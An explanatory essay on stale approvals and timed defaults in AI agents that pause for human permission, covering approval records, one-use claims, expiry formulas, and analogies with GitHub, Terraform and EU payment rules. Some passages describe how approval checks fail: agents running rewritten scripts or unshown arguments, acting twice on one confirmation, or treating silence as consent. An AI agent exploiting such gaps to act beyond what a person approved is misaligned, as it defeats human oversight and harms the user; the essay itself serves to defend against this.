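# Stale approvals and silence as consent when AI agents wait for an answer

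## What can go wrong between an agent's question and its action

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages, editing files and booking travel. Designers commonly make agents stop and ask a person a question before certain actions. A person at the screen answers within seconds, so little can change in the meantime, but a person who is away may answer hours or days later, or never. A *deferred decision* is a question that an agent asks a person and that the person answers, or that times out, long after the agent asked it.

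The way organisations use agents leads to deferred decisions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 15 of 20 case studies of deployed agents could run asynchronously, without anyone waiting for the result, and that some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The software also allows long waits. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a request for permission can stay pending indefinitely, and if the wait may outlast the running program, the program can exit and resume later from a saved session. A question can therefore still be pending after a weekend, by which time the facts behind it may have changed.

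### Five moments and the gaps between them

Suppose that at 17:00 on Friday, an agent that arranges business travel finds a non-refundable £420 fare for a meeting and asks its user whether to book it. The user has already left for the weekend, opens the question on Monday and says yes at 09:00, 64 hours after the agent asked. By then the fare is £515 and the organiser has moved the meeting to another day, but the agent makes the booking.

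This decision has five steps: the agent observes the facts, the agent asks, the user sees the question, the user answers, and the agent acts. The facts can change in each of the four intervals between steps, for different reasons.

Between observing and asking, the agent's model has to interpret what it found and decide what to do next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a web browser, traces a class of faults to this kind of delay, during which scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page. The delay often lasts only seconds, but it can be much longer. An agent that looked up fares at noon, spent the afternoon on hotels and asked at 17:00 would show its user a price that was already five hours old.

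Between the time an agent asks a question and the time a person sees it, which could be a whole weekend, other people and programs may draw on the same seats, stock or budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe approvals that were right when the agent requested them but wrong by the time they arrived, because other operations had used up the money or the quota. The agent may also change the situation it asked about if it keeps working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions compete for one person's attention. Each question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the missing information and withdraws it, and the agent can save time by working in the meantime.

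Then the user reads the question and thinks. A careful person may check a calendar or ring a colleague before agreeing to a costly purchase, which makes this interval longer. Unless the software refreshes the question, the screen on Monday still shows Friday's price of £420, and that is the price the user approves at 09:00.

The last problem is the delay between the answer and the action, which a queue, a restart or a scheduled payment run can lengthen. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance claims agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a payout of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review, but the old approval is still in the system.

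The clock that matters has to start at the observation. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, use the term *grounding age* for the time from the observation of the facts to the action, so that the figure takes in every delay along the way:

grounding age = time of action − time of observation

When the user says yes at 09:00 on Monday, the fare is 64 hours old, or 69 if the price came from the noon search. Answering a question doesn't update the facts in it, so a system that accepted any yes given within the last hour would allow the booking at 09:01 despite the old fare.

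None of this requires an attacker. Shraga and colleagues used five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, to measure how often an action that was acceptable when checked had become unacceptable eight control steps later. The share ranged from 3.4% to 24.7%, depending on the simulator. These changes came from the ordinary running of the systems, and the spread is a reason not to assume that facts go out of date at the same rate everywhere. The percentages do not carry over to human approvers, because the approver in the test was a fixed rule and a step represents a different length of time in each simulator.

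Computer security has long called this general pattern a *time-of-check to time-of-use error* (TOCTOU). A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had stayed the same. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program with administrator rights that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between those steps, an attacker swaps the file for a link to another one, which the user has no right to change. The check was correct for the original file, but the program writes to the other one. The same error can occur with budgets. In an example from Peng and Wu, a team has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. Both requests pass the check because 1 credit remains, both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11. In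 ordinary software, the gap between check and use can last a fraction of a second, but when an agent waits for a person's approval, it can last from Friday to Monday.

### A yes to other facts, and no yes at all

Suppose instead that the user never answers, and the designer has given the agent a *timed default*, a rule for what to do if no answer arrives by a deadline. Here the rule is to book at 09:00 on Monday, so the agent buys the same seat at £515 for the same wrong day.

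The bill is the same in both cases, but the fault is different. In the original story, the user gave an *approval*, an explicit yes to a described action, but the description gave a £420 fare and the old meeting date. This was a *stale approval*, one that fit the facts it was based on but no longer fit the facts at the moment of action. In the variant, the user approved nothing, and whoever set the timer made the decision instead.

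If the fare had stayed at £420 and the meeting had not moved, the approval would not have been stale, because the user would have got exactly what they agreed to. The timed booking, however, would still have been a purchase that nobody agreed to. A perfect check of the price and the calendar at 09:00 would stop the bad booking in both versions of the story, but it would not make the user's silence count as consent. Whether silence counts depends on other matters, such as whether the user accepted the timer beforehand, and on how contract and consumer law treat silence.

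Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced a stale approval on a running system. In a coding agent with several sessions open, one session read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. Then the first session's approval came through. The component that carries out the writes confirmed who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and which version of the permissions applied. Each of these checks gave the right result, and nobody had revoked anything. But the component did not check whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer version. This single execution shows that the fault can occur, but not how often.

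Designers can specify that an agent must not treat the lack of an answer as approval. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, limits how long each agent question can wait and states that an expired question, a cancellation or an unavailable channel "is not approval". Other designers have chosen to let the agent go on without an answer, using the timers that appeared in coding agents in 2026.

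### How each remedy can feed the other fault

An obvious fix for stale approvals is an *expiry*, a time after which an approval, or a question still waiting for one, no longer permits the action. If the fare question expires after 24 hours, it lapses on Saturday at 17:00, and the user can no longer approve the stale booking on Monday. But the question is still unanswered, so the agent must drop the trip, ask again or fall back on a default. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize fixed timeouts on file changes, because a short one cuts off a reviewer who takes time to think, and a long one still lets through a file that somebody edited a minute after the question.

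Rechecking the facts before the action is more selective, but it also creates questions. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted business cases through two controllers. The first checked each action once and let the approval stand, while the second reopened the decision whenever a relevant fact changed. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, given how the cases turned out, 15 took effect under the first controller and one under the second. The share of proposed actions sent to a person was 11.6% under the first and 32.6% under the second. The researchers wrote the cases and the rules, and they deliberately gave the first controller no way to recheck, so I would put no weight on the size of either difference, though the direction is harder to dismiss.

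When a recheck cancels an approval, the agent has to ask again, and the person may be away then too. Peng and Wu saw the extreme case in a test where competing transfers drew on the same budget during a one-second wait for approval. Rechecking prevented any overspending but cancelled every pending approval.

Timed defaults solve the problem of unanswered questions but make the problem of stale facts worse. If the deadline falls *w* hours after the question, every default action relies on facts that are at least *w* hours old. Many people who answer do so early, and they may have new information. A user who has heard about the meeting, for example, can say no, but an agent that acts because the deadline has passed has learned nothing new. Shortening *w* gives the agent fresher facts but gives fewer people time to reply, and lengthening it does the reverse, so a designer can't reduce both problems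 by adjusting *w* alone.

### Clarifying questions, approvals and standing instructions

What a timer does also depends on what the agent asked. The travel agent might put any of these to its user:

- "Would you rather fly in the morning or the evening?" This is a *clarifying question*. The agent lacks a fact or a preference.
- "Shall I book this £420 fare?" This asks for approval of one action. The agent knows what it would do and lacks permission.
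- "May I book any fare under £450 for this client without asking?" This asks for a *standing instruction*, a rule that covers actions nobody has yet described.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to separate missing facts, such as which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, from missing permission, such as whether to delete a file permanently. When models stopped to ask, the experimenter replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." That reply settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but was far less reliable when a fact was also missing. A timer that treats silence as a yes has the same weakness, because it supplies no fact. It is also not always easy to tell the two kinds of question apart. The three people who labelled the scenarios agreed more often on whether the agent should act at once than on what it should do instead.

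When a timer runs out on a clarifying question, the agent guesses. Guessing "morning" may do little harm if the user has already approved the trip and the ticket is changeable. If the timer runs out on a request for approval and the agent books anyway, it acts without permission, though the loss is limited to one fare. If the agent treats silence as consent to a proposed standing instruction, it gains authority for a whole series of purchases, which is hard to defend. Once the user has agreed to such an instruction, a timer can be useful for ending it on a set date.

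Standing instructions also go stale. The agent looks up the current fare each time, but the user's circumstances may have changed since they accepted the rule. The £450 ceiling would have stopped the £515 booking on Monday, but if the fare had stayed at £420, the same rule would have let the agent buy a ticket for a meeting that had moved.

Software often sends requests for permission and requests for clarification through one channel. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, distinguishes the two but routes both through a single component that pauses the agent until a reply arrives. Anthropic's developer kit also uses one function for both. The developer then has to write only one waiting routine, but a single timeout on that routine would treat guessing a flight time and making a purchase without permission as the same event. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which covers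 agents for long scientific projects, keeps the two kinds of request apart. The user can choose a setting that lets the agent pass some pauses by itself, but no setting lets it pass a permission request or a high-risk confirmation.

An answer can also approve more than the agent asked about. Anthropic's documentation lists "approve and remember" as a possible reply, which allows the action and stores a rule so that matching requests skip the prompt in future. A user clearing a backlog on Monday morning could, with one click, approve both the fare in question and any later fares that match the rule.

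## Recording exactly what was approved

Suppose the travel software stores the user's Monday answer as a single value, "approved: yes". When the booking component reads that value at 09:01, it can't check the approval against the current facts. The value includes neither a price nor a date, so the component would accept a fare of £515 as readily as £420, and would book the trip even though the meeting has moved. If the agent had two questions open over the weekend, the value also doesn't show which one the user answered.

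Published security flaws show the same weakness in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 advisories (vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval still counted after something had changed. OpenClaw, for example, ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval did not specify exactly what would run. Cursor displayed a command without its hidden arguments, and OpenClaw treated approval of one exact command as permission to run the same program with different arguments. The selection rules admitted only cases of this kind, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the counts don't show how common the fault is. But the 12 cases show that an approval record that lacks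 detail can fail even when the person answers immediately.

Software kits for building agents differ in how closely they tie an approval to a specific action. In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain matches answers to waiting actions by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to one call and to a fingerprint of its arguments, a short code that changes if the arguments do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists ChatGPT Actions and LangChain among the systems that attach approval to the tool rather than the literal command. In the travel example, such an approval would identify the booking tool but not the flight or the fare.

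### The record for the fare

A record that software can check later needs these entries:

- the exact action, with all its parameters
- the facts the person saw, with the time of observation and a version number or fingerprint for each source
- the *validity conditions*, which are facts that must still hold when the agent acts
- the expiry
- the approver, with the time of the answer and the way the system identified them
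- an identifier that the system can spend once

The action's parameters are easy to confuse with the validity conditions. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes them by whether the request states the fact. A fact stated in the request, such as its target, is part of the action's description, while an outside fact that the decision relies on is a premise, which the system must look up separately. The booking request includes the fare and the flight number but not the meeting date, so a record that only copied the request would omit the date, even though the whole purchase depends on it.

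For the £420 fare, with some invented details, the full record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TRIP-88/booking-1, good for one purchase, unspent |
| Action | Buy one non-refundable economy seat, London to Edinburgh, flight 214, Thursday 15 October, 08:10, for A. Shah, on the company card, at £420 in total |
| Facts shown | Fare £420 (quote 5531); meeting in Edinburgh on Thursday 15 October at 14:00 (calendar entry, version 3); nine seats left. Time of observation: Friday 9 October, 17:00 |
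| Validity conditions | The total price is £420; the meeting is on 15 October at 14:00; A. Shah has no other ticket for this trip |
| Expiry | Monday 12 October, 12:00, which is 67 hours after the observation |
| Approver | A. Shah, signed in on her phone; answered yes on Monday 12 October, 09:00 |

The noon expiry is only an example, because how long an approval should last is a separate choice. The nine remaining seats appear among the facts shown because they may have influenced the user, but the purchase doesn't depend on there being nine.

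The system has to write every row except the last on Friday, before it shows the question. If it recorded the facts on Monday, when the yes arrived, it would enter £515 and the new meeting date, and any later comparison would find no mismatch. With Friday's entries, the booking component finds two mismatches at 09:01, and either one is enough to stop the purchase.

An approval also has to stay linked to the facts behind it. Santos-Grueiro describes how a check can fail when the two are recorded separately. A person approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the person approves the change again but then withdraws that second approval. A check that looks separately for a live approval and for evidence of the current version finds the first approval, which is still live, and the evidence of version 8 recorded with the second. But no live approval covers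 version 8. Keeping everything in one record prevents this, as does putting the record's identifier on every piece and rejecting combinations that don't match.

### How EffectMatch binds an approval to an outcome

A correct request can still have results that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EffectMatch, a system in which the approval lists the lasting changes an action may make, and describe it in *Beyond Approved Actions*. (A different team ran the coding-agent test described earlier.) In their running example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid.

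Before the agent acts, the application that manages the invoices works out the permitted result from the request, the current data and its business rules. It specifies which records may change, how they may change, and what must stay as it is. EffectMatch turns this into the approved outcome *A*, a *multiset*, meaning a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. Repeats have to count because inserting one payment and inserting two are different outcomes. For the invoice, *A* has a single member:

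A = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid }

The approver sees the same content that EffectMatch later uses for its comparison. The agent does not help write this content, because if it derived *A* from its own request, there would be no independent check on it.

EffectMatch then binds *A* to the source of the approval, the current revision of the task's data, the revision of the agent's plan, the policy in force, an expiry and the particular execution being approved. Suppose the company blocklists the vendor after somebody has approved the payment. The agent's request is still identical, but the task's data have changed, so the old approval no longer permits the payment.

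The next step makes this a *one-use approval*, which permits a single execution and which the system uses up when that execution starts. EffectMatch first checks for stale data and expiry. Then, before any step that could have an effect, it claims the approval in an *atomic* operation, which either happens completely or not at all and which no other process can interrupt. If two workers pick up the same job, only one can make the claim, and the other finds the approval already used. If the program crashes after the claim, the approval stays used, so the user may have to answer the question again. That is inconvenient, but restoring the approval automatically could lead to a second payment. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for defining what agents may do, treats messages the same way. A reviewer can approve one message with a fixed text and recipient, and an attempt to send it uses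 up the approval even if the sending tool fails.

The system must mark the approval itself as used. Software often converts an approval into a *token*, a piece of data that one component shows another as proof of permission, but accepting each token only once doesn't stop an agent from acting twice on one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains that if an acknowledgement gets lost or the agent changes its plan, the agent may request permission again and receive a new token based on the same human confirmation. It can then use each token once and perform the action twice. EffectMatch avoids this by giving each approval a stable identifier that leads to the same single right to act, however often somebody presents it.

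Once it has claimed the approval, EffectMatch runs the invoice update inside a database transaction that it holds open, so that it can still undo everything. It collects the changes that actually occurred, *E*, and compares them with *A*. In the example, the database contains a *trigger*, a routine that runs by itself after an update, and this one adds a notification:

E = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid; insert notification for 4711 }

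The update succeeded, but *E* doesn't equal *A*, so EffectMatch undoes both changes and the invoice stays pending. It also saves the rejection so that later tasks, such as reconciling the accounts, don't start as if the invoice had been paid. If EffectMatch can't establish that *E* includes every change, it doesn't accept the result either.

Many actions can't wait inside an open transaction. When a payment request has gone to a remote service and the reply is lost, EffectMatch records the result as uncertain, doesn't resend the request and holds back the tasks that depend on it. An ordinary airline booking is probably one of these actions. Outcomes would be compared after the airline had taken the money, so the binding and the claim would have to protect against a bad purchase.

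### Testing EffectMatch

For 12 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, the researchers wrote the approved outcomes by hand and introduced four kinds of fault: a missing change, a duplicated change, a wrong value and an extra change. One task was to cancel the unshipped part of an order and refund 35 units of currency, and the faulty version refunded 36. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 produced a wrong result. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs and accepted every run without a fault. In the other nine combinations, the duplicated change left the data as the approver wanted, and EffectMatch accepted the result. A more conventional workflow, which discards its work when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 faulty runs.

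A larger test covered 206 public tasks but used the saved result of an earlier fault-free run as a weaker stand-in for approval. EffectMatch preserved all 618 fault-free runs and saved no wrong results. Without protection, 354 of 618 runs with a missing step ended in a wrong saved state, as did 138 of 618 with a duplicated step. These results show that the comparison works when somebody supplies the right answer, but not how easily a person or an application could supply one.

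The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

- Without the one-use rule, a repeated approval caused a second external effect in all 20 runs.
- Without the check on the source of the approval, EffectMatch accepted an approval from the wrong source in all 20 runs.
- Without the binding to a particular execution and starting state, 45 runs went ahead under an approval meant for a different execution. The results were correct in every one, so a comparison of outcomes alone would have accepted them.

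Since the test programs behaved the same way each time, 20 failures out of 20 are effectively one demonstration and can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Designers may not need the full system to catch stale facts, because a workflow with ordinary checks on the current state also rejected the stale request every time in the one scenario that tested for it.

The approvals are the main limit on these results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote the 12 detailed approvals in code and chose tasks in which the request left no details to decide. They didn't attempt the harder job of turning a manager's "yes, pay it" into a complete list of permitted changes. The database version also needs a restricted installation of PostgreSQL, a common database program, in which the operators have already registered the relevant tables, triggers and functions. The researchers implemented three of the 21 database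 tasks in one public collection, using independently written approvals. The business tasks ran on simulators. Language models carried out six of those tasks in 108 runs and produced the approved result every time, so EffectMatch caught only faults that the experimenters had planted.

### Approvals on GitHub, in Terraform and in EU payments

Programmers and banks already use approvals that lapse when the approved content changes, on a far larger scale than any experiment with agents.

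On GitHub, a site where programmers keep and review code, a *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes into a shared version. Reviewers may approve it days before anyone merges it. According to *About protected branches*, GitHub stores the state of the *diff*, the difference between the old code and the new, at the moment of approval. Administrators can turn on a setting that dismisses the approval as stale if the diff later changes, which can happen when the author adds commits (saved sets of changes) or somebody merges a related pull request. The approval also lapses if there is a change in the *merge base*, the last version that the proposal and the shared code have in common. GitHub added that rule in 2023. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced at the same time that an approval would count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave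 it.

The setting is optional. A looser alternative is to keep old approvals in force and require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub recommends dismissal to teams that worry about someone adding unreviewed code to an approved request. The power to dismiss an approval needs protection too. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) explains that administrators can now name the users, teams and apps that have it. They could leave an agent's account off the list.

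HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and other cloud resources from a written configuration. A user can save a plan of the proposed changes, let colleagues review it and apply it later. The company's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows that the saved file contains each resource before and after the change, the configuration, the input variables, the earlier state and the software versions. When the user applies the plan, Terraform makes only the changes in it, without asking again. The file is close to a full approval record, but it stores passwords and other secrets from the input variables as readable text, a risk with any such record. A designer who only needs to detect a change in a secret value can store a fingerprint of it instead.

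Terraform detects a stale plan using two labels on its *state*, the file in which it tracks the resources it manages. The "lineage" identifies a series of state files and the "serial" is a number that rises with each new version, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Terraform refuses to apply a plan unless both labels exactly match those in the latest state. This check takes little computation, but it covers only what Terraform has recorded. If an engineer changes a server by hand, the serial stays the same until Terraform next updates its state.

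The refusal doesn't show the user what changed. In another forum thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user returned to a plan after a couple of days and asked how to see what had changed. Terraform has no direct way to compare two plans, so the suggested answer was to print the old plan, make a new one and compare the texts. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, the user couldn't display the old plan at all. An approval record should stay readable after the approval lapses, so that the travel agent can ask a better question on Monday: "The fare has gone from £420 to £515 and the meeting has moved to Friday. What should I do?"

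European law ties approval of many online payments to a specific amount and payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), last amended in 2023, requires a bank that has to verify a customer to use at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. For remote payments, the regulation adds *dynamic linking*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either makes the code invalid. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that answers questions on these rules, notes that they don't prescribe how to identify the payee. A bank can use an account number, for example. Designers of approval records must also choose how to identify a payee, since two payees can share a name.

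| System | What the approval binds | What cancels it | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, with dismissal on | The diff and the merge base | A change to either | A change outside the code, such as a new company policy |
| Terraform saved plan | The planned changes and the version of the state | Any newer version of the state | A manual change that Terraform hasn't recorded |
| EU dynamic linking | The amount and the payee, for one use | A change to either, or the first use | A change in what the money buys |

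The last column matters for the fare because the payment rules cannot include the date of a meeting. Like the £450 standing instruction, a code tied to £420 and to the airline would have blocked the £515 charge but not a £420 seat on the wrong day. None of the three systems is at fault, since each binds the facts its own operator can see, but the travel software has to add the meeting to the validity conditions itself.

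### Approving a range to avoid repeated questions

Exact binding makes the repeated questions described earlier more frequent, since even a small change cancels an approval.

Users of these systems have run into the problem. In *Can not merge pull requests after approval due to The merge-base changed*, a GitHub discussion, people report losing approvals although nobody had added a commit. One team got its work merged by turning off the dismissal of stale approvals, which also removed the protection it provided. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes two Terraform workflows that shared a configuration. The first made no changes to it, yet Terraform then treated the second workflow's plan as stale. These individual complaints don't show how often needless cancellations happen, but they do show how people respond to them.

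Banks raised the same objection to dynamic linking. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, gave the example of online groceries. A customer pays in the evening, but the shop learns the final price only when it weighs the goods, perhaps at four in the morning, when the customer can't confirm a new amount. The Federation wanted the original code to remain valid for a higher amount if the customer had agreed to some variation and could reasonably have expected the increase. The European Banking Authority did not accept this. For card payments whose exact amount isn't known in advance, the code stays valid if the final amount is no higher than the amount the payer agreed to. If it is higher, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment.

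An agent can use the same solution and ask for approval of a range. On Friday the travel agent could have asked, "Shall I book a seat to Edinburgh for Thursday's meeting, up to £450, same day?" With *p* for the total price and *d* for the date of the flight, the record would permit any booking in the set

R = { (p, d) : p ≤ £450 and d = 15 October }

while the validity condition about the meeting stays as it was. A fare of £435 on Monday would go through without another question. A fare of £515 would not, and neither would a £420 fare after the meeting had moved. The range therefore removes only the questions that the user was willing to settle in advance.

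The record has to be more precise than the question. "Same day" could mean the day on the screen or the day of the meeting. Under the second meaning, the agent could book a Friday flight if the meeting moved to Friday, which the user may not have wanted. The formula above specifies the first meaning. The range also needs a rule for parameters it doesn't mention, such as cabin class or refunds. The safer rule is to keep them as the user saw them.

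An approved range can also work with exact checks at the moment of booking. EffectMatch tests whether two outcomes are equal, so it couldn't use "up to £450" directly. But the application could look up the current fare of £435, confirm that it is within the range, and write an exact approved outcome for that price. Santos-Grueiro allows a similar step for standing rules, as long as the service that issues permissions derives each one from a recorded scope that covers everything in the request.

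A user who approves a range gives up some control, since the agent may now spend £30 more than the fare it found on Friday. When the agent asks for approval, it should therefore display £450 at least as prominently as £420, because £450 is the amount the user is agreeing to. The approval should still permit only one purchase. Without that limit, "up to £450" becomes a standing instruction, and the agent could buy a second seat on Tuesday under the same approval.

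## Setting how long an approval lasts

The record for the £420 fare set the approval to expire at noon on Monday, an arbitrary 67 hours after the agent looked up the price. A better expiry would depend on how often the facts change, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much trouble it is to ask again.

Suppose that changes serious enough to invalidate an approval arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. If the rate never varies, the chance that none has arrived by the time the facts are *t* hours old is

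P(still valid) = e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.02, such a change happens once every 50 hours on average. The approval has a 98% chance of still fitting the facts after one hour, 62% after a day, and 28% after the 64 hours between Friday's question and Monday's answer.

Now let *L* be the loss from acting on a stale approval and *c* the cost of asking again. Acting at age *t* carries an expected loss of L(1 − e^(−λt)), which starts at zero and rises towards *L*. Asking again is worth the trouble once

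L(1 − e^(−λt)) > c

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives e^(−λt) < 1 − c/L. Taking logarithms gives the age at which the approval should expire:

t* = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

If a question takes five minutes of the time of someone who costs £48 an hour, *c* is £4. With λ = 0.02 per hour, the results are:

| Loss from a stale approval | Approval expires after |
|---|---|
| £20 | 11.2 hours |
| £200 | 1.0 hour |
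| £420, the whole ticket | 29 minutes |

When *c* is small compared with *L*, t* is close to c/(λL), so doubling either the loss or the rate of change roughly halves how long the approval lasts. If the burden of asking is at least as large as the loss from a mistake, the formula gives no expiry, because the expected loss avoided by asking again would never exceed that burden.

### When the person takes a weekend to answer

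The formula uses the grounding age, so a 29-minute limit on Friday's facts would run out at 17:29 on Friday. The user's approval on Monday would already have expired when she gave it. Asking again wouldn't help if she took another weekend to reply.

The software can avoid this by looking up the fare and the calendar again when the user opens the question. The facts are then a few minutes old when she answers, and 29 minutes is plenty of time for a booking at 09:01. The question can stay open all weekend because nobody will rely on Friday's figures. The designer can therefore limit the wait based on when the trip stops being useful, and separately limit the approval based on how quickly the facts change.

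If the software can't refresh the question, the formula needs a correction, because it assumes that asking again produces an immediate answer based on new facts. When a reply takes *w* hours, the new approval is already *w* hours old on arrival, and asking pays only if

L(e^(−λw) − e^(−λt)) > c

If acting on a stale approval would lose £200 and replies take ten hours, the age at which asking again becomes worthwhile rises from 1 hour to 11.2 hours. An approval that old has a 20% chance of being stale, so the expected loss is £40. Under the rule, the agent accepts that risk only because asking again would barely reduce it, so the designer should also consider whether the agent ought to drop the action.

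### Estimating the rate of change

A designer can estimate λ from logs by dividing the number of invalidating changes by the hours of observation, counting the hours for each question only until its first such change. Twelve changes in 600 hours give 0.02 per hour. Because twelve is a small sample, the usual 95% range is wide, from about 0.010 to 0.035 per hour. For a £200 loss, the expiry could therefore be anywhere from 35 minutes to two hours. The estimate also depends on which changes the designer counts as invalidating, which is a separate decision.

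An approval usually relies on several facts, and a rare change can matter more than a common one. Say that changes in the fare arrive at 0.015 per hour and cost £20 each, while the meeting moves at a rate of 0.005 per hour and wastes the whole £420 ticket. For short periods, the expected loss per hour is

0.015 × £20 + 0.005 × £420 = £0.30 + £2.10 = £2.40

That reaches £4, the cost of asking a question, after about 1 hour 40 minutes. A designer who considered only the fare would have set the expiry at nearly 15 hours.

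The least realistic assumption is the constant rate. Suppose the airline resets its prices at midnight, and there is a 30% chance that the change would cost the user £20. Under the simple formula, an approval based on facts from 23:00 would last until about 10:00. But just after midnight, there is only a 69% chance (0.7 × e^(−0.02)) that it is still valid, and the expected loss jumps from £0.40 to £6.28. Since asking costs £4, the approval should expire at midnight, however recent it is. Designers who know of such an event should use it, rather than the formula, to set the expiry time.

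Meetings are also more likely to move during working hours than on a Saturday night. If all the changes fall within a 40-hour working week, a rate averaged over all 168 hours understates the risk during working hours by a factor of about four and overstates it at the weekend. Counting only working hours in both λ and *t* corrects this for calendars, but not for airline fares, which may change at any time.

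The formula also treats every invalidating change as permanent. A fare that rises to £515 on Saturday and returns to £420 by Monday would fit the original approval again. Measurements from simulated systems suggest such reversals can matter a lot.

### Measuring how approvals age in five simulators

The five simulators that Shraga and colleagues used cover different kinds of automated control. DeltaIoT adjusts the radio links in a sensor network, SimTune sets parameters for simulating cloud workloads, and mRUBiS repairs faults in an online marketplace. Switch changes between image-recognition models as the load varies, and SimDex assigns jobs to servers.

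The researchers used a method they call fixed-action replay. They took an action that the controller had proposed at one step of a recorded run and used a fixed rule, the *reference checker*, to judge whether it was acceptable under the conditions at that step. In DeltaIoT, for example, an action was acceptable only if the network was losing no more than 10% of its packets. The researchers then moved one to ten steps forward in the recording and applied the same rule to the same action under the later conditions. If the verdict differed, conditions had changed in a way that mattered for that action.

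They reported three measures, and each has a different denominator:

| Measure | Actions included | What it counts | Result after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All the proposed actions | A different verdict, in either direction | 5.3% to 48.4% |
| Approval expiry | Actions that were acceptable at first and that the system let through | Actions that had become unacceptable | 3.4% to 24.7% with no protection |
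| Invalidity at the time of use | Actions that a language model approved | Actions that were unacceptable when used | 11.5% to 36.8%, in DeltaIoT |

These figures can't be compared directly, as an invented batch of 100 proposed actions shows. At first, 60 are acceptable. After eight steps, 15 of those have become unacceptable, and 20 of the other 40 have become acceptable. The verdict has changed for 35% of the actions, but only 25% of the approvals (15 of 60) have expired. If a language model had approved the 60 acceptable actions and also, by mistake, 10 that were unacceptable throughout, 25 of its 70 approvals (36%) would be invalid when used, including the 10 that were wrong from the start.

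The second measure is the most useful for setting an expiry. The first includes actions that became acceptable after a refusal, which are missed opportunities but don't lead to bad actions. The third mixes the model's mistakes with stale approvals. The researchers took the third measure from four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model approved a different set of actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the models either.

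Age had very different effects in different simulators. In mRUBiS, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, it was near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that. The share stayed roughly level in Switch and low in SimDex.

A simple calculation shows how a figure near 48% can appear at once and then stay there. Suppose an action is acceptable 60% of the time, and conditions vary so quickly that each step is like a fresh draw. Two verdicts then differ when the first is a yes and the second a no, or the reverse:

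0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

The result is the same whether the draws are one step apart or eight, because the first step has already removed almost all the useful information. Shraga and colleagues think the flat curves are consistent with frequent crossings of the limit or with conditions that don't persist, but their data don't establish the cause. In such a system, shortening an approval's expiry from eight steps to one would barely reduce the share of changed verdicts.

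The mRUBiS figures show how the constant-rate formula can overestimate change. With a 16.5% chance of change per step and no reversals, the formula gives a 76% chance of change after eight steps (1 − 0.835⁸). The observed figure was less than half that. The comparison is inexact because verdict change counts changes in both directions and misses any that reverse in between. Even so, the gap is a reason not to extrapolate from changes measured over one hour to a whole weekend.

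### Setting the expiry by distance from a limit

Two approvals of the same age can carry different risks. If a network is losing 2% of its packets and the limit is 10%, it has far more room for change than a network losing 9%. Shraga and colleagues use this distance in their proposed remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which gives each approval its own expiry:

horizon = distance to the limit / recent volatility

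The volatility is a running average of how far the reading moves in one step:

new volatility = 0.1 × latest movement + 0.9 × previous volatility

The shield also sets a minimum volatility and a maximum horizon. Without the minimum, a reading that happened not to change would produce an approval that never expired.

Suppose a network has a 10% limit on packet loss. The loss has just fallen from 7% to 6%, and the previous volatility was 0.4 percentage points per step. The new volatility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 points. The distance to the limit is 4 points, so the horizon is 4/0.46, or 8.7 steps. The shield rounds this down and accepts the approval for up to eight steps. If the loss were 9% with the same volatility, the approval would last two steps.

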